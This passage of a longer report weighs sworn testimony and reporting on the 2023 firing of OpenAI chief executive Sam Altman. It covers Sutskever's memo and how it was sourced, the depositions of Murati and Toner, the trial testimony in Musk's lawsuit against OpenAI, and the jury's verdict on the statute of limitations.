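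Toner did not name the two executives. The New York Times had reported shortly before the review ended that Murati and Sutskever had both taken concerns about Altman to the board, and that Murati had also written him a private memo questioning his management. Murati's lawyer said the claim that she had approached the board to get him fired was "flat wrong". Murati told staff that individual directors had asked her for feedback and that she had given them only "feedback Sam already knew". Her account confirms that the board heard criticism of Altman from OpenAI's chief technology officer, and it contradicts Toner's only if Murati was one of the two executives who said he should not lead the company. Toner said the executives had since "tried to kind of minimize what they told us".

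Sutskever's lawyer denied that Sutskever had approached the board. Fortune (2026) reported that two years later, Sutskever confirmed under oath that he had written the directors a memo about Altman's conduct.

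## What did sworn testimony later show about the complaints?

By March 2024 the New York Times had named Murati and Sutskever as complainants, and Murati had played down her part. On 28 March 2025, the Wall Street Journal ran an excerpt from a book by its reporter Keach Hagey. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, online-education company DeepLearning.AI's summary of Hagey's account, again lists Murati among those who expressed doubts about Altman to directors.

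Hagey also reported new details of the directors' own grievances. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that a joint OpenAI-Microsoft safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. Neither episode involved mistreatment of staff, but they are probably the sort of thing Toner meant when she said on a podcast that Altman had misinformed the board about safety processes, which she did not name.

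Hagey's sources did not speak under oath, but most of the people involved in the firing later did, when lawyers for Elon Musk and OpenAI questioned them in Musk's lawsuit. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company and its leaders in 2024, accusing them of abandoning the nonprofit mission.

### The Sutskever memo

Lawyers questioned Sutskever in San Francisco on 1 October 2025 in a deposition, which is sworn testimony taken before a trial. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had already been talking to the independent directors about Altman when they asked whether he had screenshots to support what he was saying. He thought the request had most likely come from D'Angelo, though it might have come from all three. He responded with the 52-page Sutskever memo, which he sent as a disappearing email because he worried that it would leak. He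 also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

On the first page of his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of "undermining his execs" and of "pitting his execs against one another". He testified that he held this view at the time, that he had told the directors so before he sent the memo, and that he thought they should dismiss Altman.

The last of these charges, that Altman set employees against each other, is nearly the same as the one the Post printed in December 2023. Sutskever gave it its own section in the memo. He wrote that Altman had set Daniela Amodei against Murati, and had neither accepted nor rejected demands from Daniela's brother Dario, who wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. The Amodeis had left to found Anthropic more than two years before the memo. Sutskever also gave a more recent example from his own experience,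 in which Altman had told him and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run.

Another section was titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Jason Kwon was a senior OpenAI lawyer, and the question was whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go through the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), the internal body that reviewed models before release. The allegation is more specific than anything in the December reports, which described Altman as deceptive without saying what he had lied about. But he allegedly deceived Murati, who was not a director, so the episode supports Time's description of how he treated colleagues more directly than it supports the board's statement about its own dealings with him.

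Sutskever called a third section "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback". The Post had described an employee who gave Altman critical feedback and then found him hostile and undermining. That employee may well have been Murati. If so, one of the most damaging anonymous stories of December 2023 came from the company's chief technology officer, although the Post's sources had said several employees feared retaliation.

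Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "just find a way to make them disappear". Bloomberg's source had described the same wariness among employees who approached the board. The charge of psychological abuse, however, does not appear in the memo's opening accusation or in any of the section titles that the lawyers read aloud.

### What Sutskever had not checked

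Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, went through the memo asking Sutskever where its allegations had come from, and he usually named Murati. He said she had supplied most or all of the screenshots. These included a review she had written of Altman, everything in the section on the DSB and, he thought, text messages between Altman and Brockman.

Sutskever had not checked Murati's claims with the people who could confirm them. He wrote in the memo that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for creating chaos and pitting people against each other. Murati had told him this and said she heard it from Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. Toner, who had received the memo, later made the disputed claim that Y Combinator had "fired" Altman. Sutskever also did not ask Kwon what Kwon had told Altman about the DSB. He did not speak to Diane Yoon about the alleged retaliation, although she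 had sat in on meetings between Murati and Altman. He suggested in the memo that the directors might want to talk to two other colleagues, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but he did not know whether they had.

Eddy asked why he had not spoken to the people he named. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He had "fully believed" Murati.

The December reports are weaker evidence than readers could have known at the time, because the directors heard Murati's criticisms from her and then heard many of them again from Sutskever, in a long document that looked like separate confirmation. Screenshots are still better evidence than recollection, and coming from one person does not make them false. But Murati chose which ones to pass on, and Sutskever did not look for any that contradicted her criticisms.

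He admitted that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through DSB review or whether Altman had wanted it to. "Back then, I thought I knew it," he said, adding that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Asked whether he had learned any facts that changed his view, he said no, so he was admitting a fault in his method but not withdrawing the accusation.

He also called the process that led to the firing "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. Although he was one of the four who voted for the dismissal, he largely agreed with WilmerHale's finding that the directors had made no full inquiry.

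Eddy then asked how long he had considered removing Altman, and he said "at least a year". He confirmed a sentence she read from Hagey's article, which said he had been waiting for a moment when the "board dynamics" would allow it. He meant a board on which most members were "not obviously friendly with Sam", which came about when several directors left in quick succession. He corrected Hagey on another point, saying he had not expected employees to cheer the firing, only that they would not "feel strongly either way". He had therefore already made up his mind when he wrote the memo. The conduct he described in it may have been what convinced him, but he was arguing a case, and the directors needed to read the memo that way.

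Sutskever's testimony about Toner's paper helps Altman a little, because it shows that Altman was not alone in wanting her off the board. Sutskever thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such an article. He had discussed Toner's possible departure with Altman and had at one point supported it. In these answers, Sutskever did not address the directors' complaint that Altman had misquoted McCauley to get Toner removed.

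When Eddy asked about Anthropic, Sutskever recalled that in the weekend after the firing the directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, and that Toner seemed the most supportive. He did not know which company approached the other first, and the talks ended quickly. The talks might suggest a motive for the firing other than Altman's conduct, but nobody in the deposition said that the idea of a merger existed before he was fired.

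Sutskever still owned part of OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. On his lawyer's instruction, he would not say what his stake was worth, but in court the following May he put it at about $7 billion, up from about $5 billion in November 2025, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The stake gave him a financial reason to protect OpenAI and, by extension, its chief executive, which makes his confirmation of the memo more believable. However, he had also founded a competitor, Safe Superintelligence, so some of his interests conflicted with OpenAI's.

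### Murati's testimony

The trial opened in Oakland, California, at the end of April 2026. Musk's lawyers wanted the jury to distrust Altman. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that they used the words of Murati, Sutskever and Toner against him in cross-examination.

Jurors saw Murati's deposition on video on 6 May. She said her concern was that Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", as the Reuters reporters Bensinger and Babu (2026) quote her. That is close to what Time's sources had said about him letting people believe he agreed with them. She agreed that he had undermined her and pitted executives against one another. Had he been candid with her by the autumn of 2023? "Not always," she said, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*.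 She also said he was "creating chaos", an echo of the "pockets of chaos and delays" in the Post. (Bloomberg Law's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* has her using the phrase about Musk, but Bensinger and Babu, and Business Insider's report of the same testimony, have her using it about Altman.)

Murati's most specific evidence was about the DSB, of which Sutskever had no first-hand knowledge. She testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). She checked with Kwon and found that what he and Altman were saying was "not the same thing", so she made sure the model went through the review to be safe. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she said "No."

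Murati described conversations she took part in, so her testimony is much stronger evidence than the version in the memo. But it is still her understanding of a disagreement between Altman and Kwon. Altman might have lied about what Kwon said, misheard him, or taken a guarded answer for permission. Kwon's own sworn account would help show which happened. By Murati's account, the model did not skip the review, so the alleged lie did not have the effect that makes it sound so serious.

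Murati said her criticism was "completely management related", and she did not present it as a safety scandal. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, quoting Business Insider, adds that she thought Altman had trouble making decisions on "big controversial things". The accounts of her testimony include deception, chaos and undermining, but not psychological abuse.

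On 30 September 2022, Murati wrote a list of complaints about Altman's management and apparently gave it to him, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). She wrote that constant panic "generates chaos and churn" and that pressure to change priorities kept shuffling people and projects around. She also asked him to bring his concerns to her directly, writing "I don't want to find out from others". She wrote the list more than a year before the firing, so she can't have invented these grievances to justify it. The list also supports her statement that she gave directors feedback Altman had already heard. In the passages Field quotes, though, she complains of disorder and of being bypassed, and doesn't accuse him of lying.

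She testified that she wanted him to continue as chief executive and had pressed the directors to explain more fully why they had removed him. She said OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Field reports that she was the first to sign the employee letter. This largely explains how senior leaders could complain about Altman in October and demand his return in November. At least one of them had wanted him to manage better, and thought that losing him overnight could destroy the company. Her example also shows that signing the letter is not evidence that someone had never complained.

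### The directors and Altman in court

Toner, who also testified by video, described a larger and less flattering role for Murati. She said the process began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about Altman. Sutskever's lawyer had denied in 2024 that his client approached the board, but that denial is now hard to believe. Toner testified that Sutskever's and Murati's concerns had added materially to the directors' own, and that the directors' conversations with Murati were "a significant factor in our decision to fire Sam". After the firing, she said, Murati was waiting to see which way the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner called her "remarkably passive" and said Murati showed no interest in telling her team about her conversations with the directors.

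Both women's accounts of what happened before the firing could be true. Murati may have repeated familiar criticisms without asking for Altman's removal, and the directors may have found them decisive anyway. Sutskever's court testimony makes this harder to believe. He said he had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time", Reuters reports, which suggests that she at least knew her screenshots might be used against him. Murati's text messages also seem at odds with her request for a fuller explanation. Early on the Monday after the firing, she told Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive, though she may have found those reasons inadequate.

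Toner repeated under oath what she had said publicly about the cause of the firing. She testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour "related to his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Field reports that she also included management problems in the pattern. Her testimony places the staff complaints among the reasons for the firing, as the Post's sources had, alongside Altman's dealings with the board.

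Toner also testified that she was not surprised to learn from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released, because she was used to the board not being very informed (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, testified that she too was upset that Altman had released ChatGPT without involving the board. Zilis has children with Musk and is hardly a neutral witness in his lawsuit, but she took no part in firing Altman and had no need to defend the firing.

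McCauley also testified about the decision to dismiss Altman. Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) reports that former board members criticised Altman's honesty and integrity. Toner and McCauley had already made that criticism together in The Economist, so their testimony repeats it under penalty of perjury but doesn't add a new witness.

Sutskever testified on 11 May and confirmed the memo's main accusations. Reuters reported that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board, but his deposition supports only the narrower claim that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and collected the screenshots after the directors asked for them. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that he supported the firing because an environment "where executives don't have the correct information"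 could not achieve any grand goal. This is perhaps the clearest link anyone has drawn between the complaints about management and the complaint about candour, because in Sutskever's view Altman misinformed his executives much as the board said he misinformed the board. Sutskever again faulted his fellow directors for rushing, and added that they had accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good". He said he had signed the employee letter to keep OpenAI from being destroyed.

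Other witnesses supported Altman or at least doubted the board. Nadella, of Microsoft, called the firing "amateur city" and said he "never got clarity" about the lack of candour behind it. Taylor, still OpenAI's chairman, testified that Altman had been "forthright" with him and the other directors, but he had joined the board only after the events in dispute.

Altman testified on 12 May. Under questioning from Musk's lawyer, he disagreed with the witnesses who had depicted him as dishonest, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Most people could say little more when asked about their own character, but this general denial does not explain what Kwon told him about the DSB or what he said to other directors about McCauley. Peters reports that when The Verge asked Altman why the board had lost trust in him, he said that was a better question for the directors.

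### The verdict

On 18 May the jury rejected Musk's $150 billion claim against OpenAI and Altman because he had sued too late (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Once the jurors found that he had missed the deadline set by the statute of limitations, they did not need to decide whether he was right.

The verdict therefore did not settle who told the truth about November 2023. Musk's case was about what OpenAI's founders had promised him and whether they had broken those promises by building a business. The jury was not asked to decide whether Altman had misled his directors or retaliated against Murati. That evidence was admitted because it bore on Altman's credibility, and a juror could have believed all of it and still found that Musk filed his claims too late.

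Murati discussed the firing again on 4 June at a Bloomberg technology conference in San Francisco. The News International's *Former OpenAI CTO returns after 18 months with warning for AI industry* (2026) described it as her first major media appearance since leaving OpenAI. She said that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not moved quickly to bring Altman back, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). She also said that, however chaotic things had looked from outside, she had always known she needed to provide continuity and stability. This reads like a reply to Toner's description of her as waiting to see how things would turn out. Her remarks concerned what she did after the firing, and she did not take back the criticisms of Altman that she had made under oath.
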